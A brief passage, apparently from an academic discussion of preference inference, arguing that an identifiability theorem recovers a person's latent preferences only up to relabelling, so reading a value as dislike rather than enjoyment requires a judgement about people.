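Assuming a particular planner could let us recover some measure of her preferences, but the theorem identifies latents only up to relabelling. A number for how much she dislikes getting wet contains the same information as one for how much she enjoys it, with the sign reversed. To interpret the number as a dislike, the designer needs a judgement about people that neither the model nor the theorem provides.
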